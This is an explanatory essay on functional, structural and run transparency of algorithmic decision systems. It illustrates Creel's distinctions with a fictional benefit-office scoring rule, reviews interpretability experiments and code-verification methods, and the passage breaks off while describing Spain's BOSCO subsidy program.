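# Functional, structural and run transparency of algorithmic decision systems

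## Algorithms, programs and runs, and what makes them opaque

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes, or contributes to, decisions about people or cases, together with the data it uses. Tax offices use such systems to pick returns for audit, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals to suggest diagnoses. Critics often call them opaque and lawmakers ask for more transparency, but both words cover several conditions. A person may not know the rule a system follows. Someone who knows the rule may not know how the software carries it out, and someone who knows both may still be unable to find out what happened to one file on one day. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls these three kinds of knowledge functional, structural and run transparency. She uses "opacity" to mean a lack of transparency.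 The three terms are based on an older distinction in computer science between an algorithm, a program and a run.

### From the rule to the run

An algorithm is an abstract procedure. Donald Knuth (1977), in *Algorithms*, defined it as a set of rules for getting a specific output from a specific input, with each step precise enough for a machine to execute once someone has translated it into a computer language. Long division, for example, is an algorithm that people used long before computers existed. A program is an algorithm written in a programming language, such as Python or C. A run is one execution of a program. *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* (2023) describes a program as solving the original problem only when someone executes it with concrete input data on a specific computer.

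A fictional benefit office wants to catch doubtful claims before it pays them. Its staff cannot look into every claim, so the office gives each one a score.

| Feature of the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Address changed in the past year | 2 |
| Income reported late | 2 |
| Two or more employers | 1 |
| Earlier overpayment | 3 |
| Documents missing | 1 |

A scoring model is a rule that adds points for a few features and compares the total with a threshold. For example, an office might pay claims with fewer than 5 points and have a member of staff review the rest. A claimant who moved in March and reported income late has 4 points and is paid. If one payslip were also missing, the claimant would have 5 points and would have to wait for a review.

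The table and the threshold are the algorithm. If the office publishes the five features but not their points, a claimant with an earlier overpayment and a late income report cannot tell whether a review will follow. Under the real points the total is 5, which triggers a review, but if every feature counted for 1, the total would be 2. Information about the office's computers would not help the claimant, because the missing points are part of the algorithm.

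Suppose the office now publishes the whole table. Another claimant, who has moved house and reported income late, leaves the question about employers blank. The table has no line for blanks, but the code has to handle them. If the program stores a blank as "no", the claim stays at 4 points and the office pays. If the program counts an unanswered question as a missing document, the claim reaches 5. These two programs arguably follow different algorithms, since they give different results for the same form. The table falls short of Knuth's standard of precision because it doesn't cover blanks, and if the office added a line about them, their treatment would become part of the rule. But rules written for people tend to have such gaps, and whoever writes the code fills them, often without telling anyone.

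A third claimant had an overpayment last year and reported income late this year, which should score 5 points. The program looks for overpayments in a file of last year's records. That file failed to load on the night the claim was processed, so the program found no overpayment, gave the claim 2 points and passed it for payment. The table was right and the code was the same as on any other night. Only a record of that run would show what went wrong.

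Philosophers of computing often distinguish more levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists six, taken from the logician Giuseppe Primiero: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and execution. In the benefit office, the intention is to stop wrong payments, and the specification might require that every claim receive a score before payment day. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the one below it, and there are many ways to meet that standard. Many algorithms can meet one specification, many programs can implement one algorithm, and many machines can run one program. A fault can therefore occur at any level, including the top ones. The score might meet the specification and still fail the intention, for instance if it mostly picks out people who move often and whose claims are in order.

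The line between algorithm and program is less firm than this ladder suggests. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, imagines a professor who teaches an algorithm to a class and asks the students to program it. The students write different programs, and Yanofsky proposes to define the algorithm as the set of all programs that express it. Two programs that perform unrelated steps in opposite orders, for example, belong to the same set. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no equivalence relation can settle which programs express the same algorithm, because reasonable people can disagree about particular cases and a chain of tiny changes can connect two plainly different algorithms. The question is still being debated, and *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) offers a new formal account of what it means for a program to implement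 an algorithm.

The benefit office can run into this problem too. Suppose one program adds up all five lines of the table and another stops as soon as the total reaches 5. Both send the same claims to review. But if the second program works down the table in order, a claimant who has moved, reported late, worked for two employers and had an overpayment gets a score of 8 from the first program and 5 from the second. Whether these are two algorithms or one depends on whether the score counts as an output. It therefore helps to say which outputs matter when asking an office for "the algorithm".

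### Learning algorithms and learned models

The office's staff might have chosen the points themselves, from experience, or used software to derive them from old claims. If they used software, "algorithm" could refer to either the learning algorithm, which is the procedure that fits a model to data, or the learned model, which is the decision rule that the procedure produces.

A simple case is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It multiplies each of its yes-or-no inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and returns one if the sum passes a threshold and zero otherwise. The benefit score has the same form. The standard procedure for learning the weights starts with arbitrary values and goes through past claims for which someone has established the right answer. When the current weights wrongly let a claim through, the procedure raises the weight of each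 of the claim's features; when they wrongly flag a claim, it lowers those weights. It repeats the pass until the errors stop or the programmer stops it.

The learning algorithm contains no rules about addresses or overpayments. It might give an earlier overpayment 3 points when applied to one city's claims and 1 point when applied to another's. So a person can understand the learning algorithm completely without knowing any of the weights that decide a claim. An office that names the learning method it bought has disclosed very little about how it treats claimants.

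Creel notes in a footnote that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Functional transparency applies to both, and Creel encourages others to subdivide the category where that helps. Several writers have drawn similar distinctions. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton reserves "algorithmic transparency" for the learning procedure. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) collects two further proposals, both about deep neural networks, which are learned models built from many layers of simple weighted units. Boge separates opacity about how such a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Søgaard separates the question of why a network gives a certain output for a certain input from the question of why training on the data produced the weights it has.

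A researcher can know every line of the training code and still not understand how a network's weights change during training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this lack of understanding "learning opacity". For somebody whose claim is under review, the learned model matters first because it produced the score. The learning process becomes relevant when that person asks why an overpayment should count for 3.

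### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a company guards a trade secret or an agency fears that people will game its rules. Canada's impact assessment includes a scored question about trade secrecy. The second is lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it does not help them understand the system. The third is a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. A learning algorithm optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once, and the result may not break down into the kind of reasons that people give one another.

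Each of these sources of opacity can occur at any of the three levels. The weights of the benefit score, for example, could be opaque because the office withholds them or because a claimant cannot understand the table. They could also be opaque because there are too many of them to interpret. If the office replaced its five lines with a network of several million weights, it could publish every weight and even the best engineers available could still be unable to explain in ordinary terms which features of a claim affect the result.

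Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and studies only the opacity that remains for "skilled and knowledgeable creators and users". This is a sensible restriction for a philosopher of science, because disclosure and training can, in principle, fix the first two problems but not the third. In a benefit office, secrecy and lack of skill may well matter more, because a claimant who faces a five-line score has trouble only if the score is secret or the table is hard to read. Creel's three kinds of knowledge still describe what that claimant lacks, but Creel does not explain who ought to have access to that knowledge.

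In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) treat transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as job candidate, recruiter or auditor. In their account, a system is transparent to people in a role to the degree that its structure provides answers to the questions they are entitled to ask. They set aside whether the person would understand the answer, arguing that an answer must exist before anyone can explain it well.

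### Creel's definitions and their purpose

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the whole system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran in a particular instance, including the hardware and the input data. Other writers use the same words differently. Brännström and colleagues use "structural" to refer to the flow of information through a decision process, and they note that for software this is often closer to Creel's functional transparency than to Creel's structural transparency.

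Creel acknowledges a debt to David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. Marr held that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, because addition fits our ideas about a fair bill (buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the items makes no difference). The middle level is how it represents numbers and the procedure it follows, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical machinery, which might be gears or wires.

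According to Creel, functional transparency resembles Marr's middle level and run transparency the bottom one. Structural transparency, the knowledge of code, therefore has no level of its own in Marr, and Marr's top level has no counterpart in Creel. A person could have all three of Creel's transparencies and still not know why the office should add points at all, when it could simply review everyone with an earlier overpayment. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes Creel's scheme as a refinement and extension of Marr's ideas and applies it to the computer-assisted proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken that four colours suffice for any map. No person can survey the full proof, but mathematicians can know the algorithm and follow how the code carries it out. According to the paper, this entitles them to trust the run provisionally without inspecting it.

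Creel wants transparency for two reasons, the first of which is scientific explanation. On several leading accounts, explaining a phenomenon means identifying parts and the causal relations among them, and a list of inputs and outputs provides neither. Creel's example comes from the Large Hadron Collider, where software keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second. Physicists there were considering using deep learning to sort the collisions, and some objected that nobody could then reconstruct why the software had kept one collision and discarded another.

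The second reason is to find faults. Creel calls these artifacts, meaning results or behaviour that the designers neither expected nor wanted. Often nobody can check a computed result except by computing it, so they have to look at how the system produced it.

Other philosophers were more pessimistic about the same difficulties. Paul Humphreys argued that where opacity cannot be eliminated, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg thought that no method could make some complex climate models transparent in the sense they had in mind. Creel accepts that some opacity will remain and that a system's record of success matters. But Creel replies that each of these critics considered only one form of transparency, and that when one form is unattainable, another may still be available and may be enough for the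 task.

Both reasons come from scientific practice, but one applies to public decisions better than the other. A claimant who asks for an explanation usually wants grounds for accepting or contesting a decision, rather than an account of parts and causes. The argument from fault-finding applies almost unchanged. When the benefit office pays a claim without review, nobody later checks whether the claim was sound, so nobody could tell from the results alone that last year's records had failed to load.

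## Functional transparency, or knowing the rule the system follows

Creel defines functional transparency as knowledge of the high-level rules of the whole system, which amounts to knowing which algorithm the program instantiates. It does not require knowing what parts the program has or how they work together, which falls under structural transparency. A claimant who knows the benefit office's table, its threshold and its treatment of blanks has functional transparency without having seen any code.

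Functional transparency requires a high-level statement of the rule that a person can grasp. Creel counts large neural networks as functionally opaque even to someone who has every weight. That person could trace an image through thousands of artificial neurons and work out how the network will classify it, but would not know why it gets that image right or how much each neuron contributed. The full list of weights is still arguably an algorithm in Knuth's sense, because a machine can execute it step by step. Creel doesn't say how short or intuitive the statement of the rule has to be, and there may be no sharp answer. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) puts readable and unreadable models on one spectrum of complexity, along which expert inspection gradually becomes infeasible.

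Knowing the learning algorithm is not enough to know the learned model, as the benefit office's points showed, and this is also true of deep networks. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* notes that students in a first machine learning course often program the training procedure themselves. Someone who also had the data and a record of every random choice could rerun the training and get the same network. But they would only have its list of weights, which would not help them state the rule the network follows.

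### Programs that evolve

Creel's main example of a rule that nobody wrote is genetic programming, which loosely imitates natural selection. It starts with a large pool of "chromosomes", strings that each hold a small piece of a possible program. The software assembles the pieces into programs and runs them on a task that a person has set. It keeps the programs that do best, randomly swaps pieces between them, randomly alters some pieces, and runs the new generation on the task. After many rounds the surviving program may do the task well, but it is often long and unintuitive.

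The benefit office could evolve a program in this way by testing candidates on old claims with known outcomes. The winning program might compare the number of employers with the number of address changes, double the result if a document is missing, and apply a different formula to claims filed in March. Any programmer could read each line, but the staff who started the process might still be unable to say what policy the program follows.

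They would know some things about it, for instance that it is a program of a certain type built from certain operations. As Creel puts it, we can know the class of algorithms into which the result falls without knowing the algorithm itself. For example, one popular type of model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a short series of tests to the case. That description is easy to understand, but *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) calculates that writing out a model of 500 trees, each applying up to six tests in a row, takes 32,000 separate rules.

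Evolved rules are not always opaque. Symbolic regression, which often uses genetic programming, searches for a formula that fits the data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes it as a search for simple expressions that people can inspect directly. If the search penalises length, a formula that no human wrote can be as easy to read as one from a textbook. Creel says only that a program "may" fail to be functionally transparent if it developed autonomously, and this caution seems right. The opacity comes from the program's length and strangeness, which are both more likely when no human wrote it, because nobody had to understand it to produce it.

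### Kludges and climate models

People can also lose track of the rule in a program they wrote themselves. Creel's example is climate models, which scientists build from sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, adding new ones over the years. The pieces rarely fit together at first, so programmers make local repairs, called kludges, that have no basis in theory. A kludge makes the model run, but nobody can say that it represents raindrops better or carries out a known statistical method. So even if a climate model has a tidy algorithm on paper, its kludges may change what the program computes.

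Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that this makes climate models opaque. In their view, scientists understand a model analytically when they can tell how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. This is hard to do. Suppose a cloud module reflects too much sunlight and the simulated Earth comes out too cold. The team can't tell which module is at fault, so it adjusts a setting in the ocean module until the temperatures match the records. They now match only because two errors cancel out. If someone later corrects the cloud module, the simulated temperatures become less accurate, so the correction looks like a mistake.

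After many such adjustments, a comparison with real weather tests the model as a whole and gives little evidence about any one part. Lenhard and Winsberg call this confirmation holism and conclude that it makes analytic understanding of complex climate models extremely difficult or even impossible. They also expect disagreement between climate models to persist. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that the causes are systematic and to some extent unavoidable. Modellers have to use simplified formulas for processes too small to simulate, tune the numbers in those formulas, and patch the code, and each of these practices weakens the boundaries between modules.

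Creel accepts that kludges reduce functional transparency and cause artifacts, but objects to the standard that Lenhard and Winsberg set, because being able to trace a success to a component is useful but isn't the same as knowing how the system works. Creel's example is a 1978 model by the economist Ray Fair, in which a strong economy outweighs other causes and gets the governing party re-elected. One can trace the model's correct predictions to a single component, the economy, without knowing how prosperity turns into votes. Creel also argues that finding artifacts sometimes requires a different kind of transparency, since some of them come from the code, the hardware or the data.

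Creel's treatment of kludges is slightly inconsistent. Creel describes them as "not related to the model's algorithmic functioning", but says a few lines later that they may alter the nature of the algorithm. It seems better to count a kludge as part of the rule whenever it changes an output. The kludge still lacks a reason, so someone who knows only the theory behind the model would not expect to find it there.

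Climate scientists may be less stuck than Lenhard and Winsberg suggest. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that they do diagnose errors despite the models' complexity, and suggests that they have a tacit working knowledge of how their models behave. O'Loughlin recommends that they write down the errors they expect and keep a repertoire of known ones. However, several recent models gave values outside the consensus range for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide). *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) uses these cases to revisit the holism argument and notes that the reasons the models went wrong have not been easy to understand. The sceptical argument probably holds for a full division of credit among a model's parts, but it is weaker as a claim about finding particular faults, which scientists can do without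 such a division.

Kludges are as likely in an office as in a laboratory. Suppose that a town renumbers its streets and the benefit program treats every household there as having moved. To stop the flood of reviews, a programmer adds a line that takes 2 points off any claim from that postcode. Some years later, a claimant in the town who has an earlier overpayment really does move. The claim scores 5 on the published table and should go to review, but the program gives it 3 and the office pays. The office can fix this by adding the exception to the table, which makes the rule messier but lets people know it again. Nobody can do the same for a climate model. Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025) says that such models have more than a million lines of code and that no individual scientist fully understands all of one.

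### Comparing the stated rule with the system's behaviour

An outsider can check for such a gap by working out what the stated rule implies for some cases and running those cases through the system. Pégny and Ibnouhsein (2018), in *Quelle transparence pour les algorithmes d'apprentissage machine ?*, define a related standard, loyalty. An algorithm is loyal if the function its provider announces to users matches the function the provider knows it to have. A route planner that steers drivers past certain businesses without telling them is disloyal. Pégny and Ibnouhsein add that, strictly speaking, the word applies to the provider, because software cannot intend to deceive anyone.

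A test of loyalty detects concealment, but the benefit office would pass it while publishing a false table if everyone there had forgotten the line about the postcode. An auditor therefore has to compare the table with what the program does rather than rely on what the staff believe. Five yes-or-no features allow only 32 different claims, so the auditor could run them all. But if all 32 test claims carried an address in a town that the postcode line doesn't affect, every result would match the table. A single mismatch shows that the documentation is wrong, while any number of matches supports it only for inputs like those the auditor tried.

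### Asking people to predict the output

Accurate documentation may still be impossible to follow, so researchers also test whether people can use what they have learned about a model to predict its outputs. They call this ability simulatability, and the test forward simulation. *ConSim* (2025) divides the test into three phases. Participants first read a description of the task, perhaps with a general explanation of the model. They then study examples together with the model's outputs. Finally, they predict the model's outputs for new inputs and are scored on the share they get right. To save money, some researchers now use a language model in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can make its predictions without relying on the explanation, in which case a high score is little evidence that the explanation would help a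 person.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments of this kind, with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. These combinations made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the researchers chose the ordinary apartments so that the model's rounded predictions were the same in every condition. Differences between the groups could therefore only come from how the model was presented.

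After ten practice apartments, participants looked at twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions much better than the other groups did (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). People who saw the clear eight-feature model had the entire rule on their screens, but they guessed its predictions worse than all the other groups, including people who saw no weights.

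Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it closely would have improved their estimates. But participants with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5).

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the estimate less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

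The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, except among participants warned that the apartment had an unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing the weights overloaded people, who then failed to notice the extra bathrooms. They also suspect that in the first two experiments people stuck too closely to their earlier guesses about the model. Those who saw the black box had wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, and this mistake brought them closer to a sensible price.

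Transparency made people worse at catching errors in three of the four experiments, and a one-line warning removed the effect. The participants were members of the public working with a single model of house prices, so trained caseworkers might behave differently. The results on prediction are more reliable. People can predict the output of a clear model if it is very small, but that advantage had already disappeared when the model displayed eight weights.

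### Experiments since then

Later studies mostly agree that showing people a model's logic has little effect on whether they use it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to forecast bicycle rentals. Their model adds up one curve for each feature, such as temperature or time of day, and participants in half of the conditions saw the curves. Those participants chose the model slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts had a clear effect. With only 40 to 56 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from transparency.

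Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, did find a benefit when participants adjusted forecasts of Walmart sales. Those who could see the forecast broken down into trend, weekly and yearly cycles, and special events made fewer harmful changes. But participants who could alter these components did more damage to the forecasts than any other group. People were most satisfied with the version that showed none of the components.

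How well people can predict a model's output seems to depend heavily on the form and length of its rule. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested very short rules for loans and fraud and found that 92–100% of answers correctly identified how a stated condition changed the prediction. Predicting the output for a whole case is harder. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested this by giving 340 people either a table of weights or a small decision tree and asking them to predict how a neural network would classify mushrooms or wines. The labels were disguised so that nobody could use prior knowledge. On mushrooms, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights.

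People with the tree fell to 63.9% for both mushrooms and wines when they had to work from memory. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the table in view, and reached 72.3% for wines. This difference matters for offices that expect claimants or staff to remember a rule. The tree and the weights were both approximations, chosen to agree with the network on 90% of the cases, so even someone who followed the tree perfectly would have made some mistakes. Another 300 people failed a simple comprehension check and did not take part, so the participants were a select group.

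Bin Rawshan and colleagues then asked participants to change one feature of a case so that the network would give the other answer. Claimants face a similar problem when they want to know what would have changed a decision. For wines, people with weights succeeded in 43.6% of attempts and people with the tree in 26.8%. Predicting an output is thus a fairly easy test of whether someone can use a rule.

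### What a correct prediction proves

Someone can also predict well without knowing the rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, invented a classifier so that they knew its rule exactly. It sorted wavy lines into two classes according to whether a certain stretch of the line held a peak or a valley. A coloured band marked that stretch, and participants had to work out the rest of the rule from 20 examples with feedback. They then predicted the class of 20 new lines. Among the 51 people whose bands were fully accurate, 23 got at least 16 right. When the researchers asked these 23 what pattern the classifier used, 12 described it correctly, 9 described something else and 2 said they had found no pattern.

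Some of the 11 may have known the rule and lacked the words for it, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. But a person can also score well without knowing the rule. Suppose a claimant believes that the benefit office reviews every claim with an earlier overpayment and no others. This belief ignores four of the five features, but it predicts the right outcome for 26 of the 32 combinations, which is 81% of claims if all combinations are equally common. If an office pays 95% of claims without review, a person who always answers "paid" is right 95% of the time. Baer and colleagues avoided this by using equal numbers of each class, as did Bin Rawshan and colleagues.

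Asking people whether they understand a system cannot replace testing whether they do. In the groups whose bands were least accurate, predictions were close to chance (54% and 53% correct), yet 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the system worked.

A low score is ambiguous too. The people who struggled with eight visible weights could see the whole rule but lacked the time, attention or arithmetic to apply it. Under Creel's definition, a system is functionally transparent if it is possible for skilled people to know the rule, so a system could qualify even if most of the people it affects could not follow it. This is a reason for a public office to run the test on claimants as well as engineers.

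The most serious limit is that a test can easily miss rare inputs. Suppose the benefit program's postcode exception affects one claim in a thousand. A test with 20 randomly chosen claims has about a 2% chance of including at least one affected claim, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 claims. A participant who knew the published table by heart would get nearly everything right, and neither participant nor tester would suspect that the table was incomplete.

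Testers can do better by choosing unusual cases, provided they know where to look. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their three-bathroom apartment because they could read the model's weights and see that it would overvalue bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor could similarly use the benefit office's table to pick out claims that it might handle badly. But the table doesn't include postcodes, so the auditor would probably have to read the code to find the postcode exception.

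## Structural transparency, or knowing how the code carries out the rule

For Creel, structural transparency requires a person to understand how the code as written brings about the result, and being able to read the code is not enough. Any programmer can read the line in the benefit office's program that takes 2 points off claims from one postcode. To know what the line does to claimants, the programmer must also find out when it runs. If it ran after the program compared the score with the threshold, it would change the recorded score but not the decision.

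Code can misapply a correct rule for years. The office's table gives 2 points for a change of address in the past year. Suppose the program subtracts the year of the move from the year of the claim and adds the points if the result is 0 or 1. Someone who moved in December and claims in January gets 2 points, as the table requires, but someone who moved in January 2025 and claims in December 2026, 23 months later, also gets them. If the second claimant also had an earlier overpayment, the program scores the claim 5 and sends it to review, although the correct score is 3 and the office should pay.

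This fault occurs when the program turns a date into a yes-or-no answer, so nobody could find it by studying the table. An auditor who ran all 32 combinations of answers would also miss it if the test fed the answers in directly.

### Following a program step by step

Creel reaches the definition by criticising two earlier ones. Humphreys held that a complex model is transparent when people can divide it into modular steps that are acceptable both individually and in combination. Humphreys also connected opacity with speed. Computers work too fast for anyone to follow, but a computation would in principle become transparent if somebody could slow it down and examine every step.

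Creel replies that the obstacle is a program's size, not its speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to watch, but a programmer can understand it a moment later from the code and the program's logs. Some computer-assisted proofs cover thousands of cases, and somebody could print them all and check them line by line. For a long enough program, though, the checking would take more than a lifetime, so nobody could gain knowledge that way. A program with five independent yes-or-no branches has 32 possible paths, and one with 30 has more than a billion. A reviewer who traced one path a minute without sleeping would need about 2,000 years to trace them all.

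Creel also thinks that dividing a program into steps is often so easy that we learn little from it. Most code in widely used languages is already divided into functions, small units that each do one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The hard part is understanding how the functions interact. Suppose one function in the benefit program removes duplicate income reports and keeps the newest copy, and another compares the date on the report with the deadline. Both work as described. But a claimant who reported on time, and then sent the same report again two weeks later to be safe, counts as late and gets 2 points.

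Humphreys's definition requires the steps to be acceptable in combination, so it rules this program out. But examining the steps one at a time won't show whether they are acceptable together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of steps.

The second definition comes from Lipton, who calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Creel considers this an improvement on Humphreys because it sets a time limit and lets people follow calculations rather than lines of code. Lipton also calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The benefit score is simulatable because a person can add its five numbers in seconds, and decomposable because its parts, such as "3 points for an earlier overpayment",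 are easy to understand.

Creel objects that a person can follow one input to its output without knowing the program. Even a complicated program may have a few easy paths. If someone submits an empty form, the program might print an error message and stop. A person who traced only that path would know almost nothing about how the program treats a real claim. Creel allows that Lipton may have meant every path, but to trace them all, or even to know that one has done so, a person already needs to know how the parts of the program fit together. Programmers often draw this knowledge as a map, with boxes for the parts and arrows for the data that pass between them. On a map of the benefit program, an arrow would run from the removal of duplicates to the check for lateness, and a reviewer who saw it might ask what happens to a report that arrives twice.

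Creel is right that tracing paths through the code is not enough, but a map of the code is not enough either. A reviewer who sees the arrow on the map still has to go back to the code to find out which copy survives. Structural transparency probably requires both the map and the tracing, and it probably comes in degrees.

Lipton's tests apply to models, and a model is only one part of a program. The claimant who moved 23 months ago can add up the points by hand and get 3 while the program gets 5. So a simulatable model can be part of a program that nobody at the office understands. With neural networks, by contrast, the code is often readable but nobody can state the rule.

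### Faults below the code

Programmers rarely write all the code their program runs. They use ready-made functions, and the programming language hides the machine code that carries out each command. Creel's example is numerical integration (adding up the area under a curve) in Python. The ready-made functions accept many kinds of data but don't always treat them as the programmer expects. When they don't, the function can return a wrong number without an error message. Tracing the program line by line may not help, because each line looks right to anyone who shares the programmer's mistaken belief about the function.

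This can happen even with rounding. Python's built-in `round` function turns 2.5 into 2 and 3.5 into 4, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. If an office's rules round half a week of benefit up to a whole week, code that simply calls `round` would underpay a claimant whose benefit comes to 2.5 weeks before rounding, but not one whose benefit comes to 3.5.

### Reviewing the code and comparing programs

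The most direct way to assess structural transparency is a code review. The reviewer needs the rule and the version of the program that the office uses. After mapping the program's main parts, the reviewer finds the code that carries out each line of the rule. In the benefit program, this leads to the date calculation, where a careful reviewer would ask what happens at the turn of the year. The reviewer then works in the opposite direction, checking which part of the rule permits each line of code that can change a score. This would catch the postcode exception, which has no counterpart in the table. Finally, the reviewer writes and runs test claims for doubtful cases, such as a score of exactly 5 or a report that arrived twice.

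A review is limited by the questions the reviewer asks. A reviewer who assumes, as the programmer did, that "the past year" means this calendar year or the last will approve the date calculation. Large programs are even harder to review. Creel describes the structural opacity of big simulations as an accident of their size and growth over time, but notes that drawing an accurate map of one may still be hard.

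Differential testing avoids some of these problems by comparing two programs. Two teams write programs for the same rule without seeing each other's code. Someone then runs the same inputs through both and looks at every case where the outputs differ. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, so a computer can generate millions of test claims. If the second team at the benefit office compared full dates instead of years, the two programs would give different results for the claimant who moved in January 2025. The staff would still have to read the code to find out which program was wrong and why. Sometimes neither program is wrong, and the outputs differ because the rule has a gap, such as the missing line about blanks.

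Creel reports that scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe, implemented the same model with two standard software packages. CLASS is written in C and CAMB in Fortran. When the scientists compared the results, they found coding errors, and they had to check details such as the accuracy of the integration before the results agreed closely enough. According to Creel, cosmologists had not known about the integration errors until then, even though the packages were popular. Many skilled people had access to the code, which suggests that access does little good unless somebody has a reason to check the relevant part.

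Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because separate teams can make the same mistake. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so two teams could misread a phrase like "the past year" in the same way and write programs that agree.

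### Proofs and languages for legal rules

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, while formal verification aims to cover every possible input. A programmer writes the specification in mathematical language, for instance that the program sends a claim to review exactly when its points under the table add up to 5 or more. The programmer then uses a software tool to prove that the code meets the specification for every input, and a computer checks the proof. No such proof exists for the faulty date calculation. A good tool would produce a counterexample, such as a move in January 2025 and a claim in December 2026.

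There is some evidence that formal verification works on demanding software. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used differential testing on compilers, the programs that translate C into machine code. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared what the results did, which exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a central part that its makers had formally verified. There the researchers found none of the errors that they found in the same part of the other compilers. The bugs they did find in CompCert were in its unverified parts.

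A proof shows only that the code matches the specification. If the person who wrote the specification defined a recent move as one in this calendar year or the last, the proof would succeed and the claimant would still wait for a review. Proofs are also expensive, and they are impossible if the office can't state its own rule precisely.

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko address this earlier step, turning the law into a precise rule, in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021). Statutes often state a general rule in one article and its exceptions in others, sometimes many pages away. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer has to gather the exceptions and rearrange them into a chain of conditions, which makes the code hard to match with the statute. Catala lets the programmer write the general rule and its exceptions separately and place each piece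 of code beside the passage of law it carries out. A lawyer can then go through the text with the programmer, article by article. If two exceptions apply to the same case and the law doesn't rank them, the program reports a conflict instead of silently picking one.

Merigoux and colleagues wrote the French family benefit rules in Catala and found a bug in the official implementation. If the benefit office's rules were in Catala, the postcode exception would have no legal text beside it, and a reader would notice. But someone still has to decide what vague phrases like "the past year" mean, though a lawyer can now see that choice and object to it. Catala also doesn't help with the programs an office already runs unless someone rewrites them.

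### Spain's BOSCO case

All of these methods except differential testing require access to the code, and governments often refuse it. Spain's courts spent years on one such refusal. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), a judgment of the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's supreme court, describes the program involved. A subsidy called the *bono social* takes 35% off the energy charge on a vulnerable household's electricity bill, or 50% if the household is severely vulnerable. Most applicants must meet an income limit that varies with the size and circumstances of the household, but large families and some pensioners qualify for the basic discount whatever their income. Since 2017, electricity companies have entered applicants' details into a ministry program named BOSCO, which checks them using tax and social security databases. BOSCO then reports that the applicant meets the requirements, that the applicant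 doesn't meet them, or that it couldn't carry out the check. The companies must follow the result, and BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that an applicant doesn't meet the requirements.

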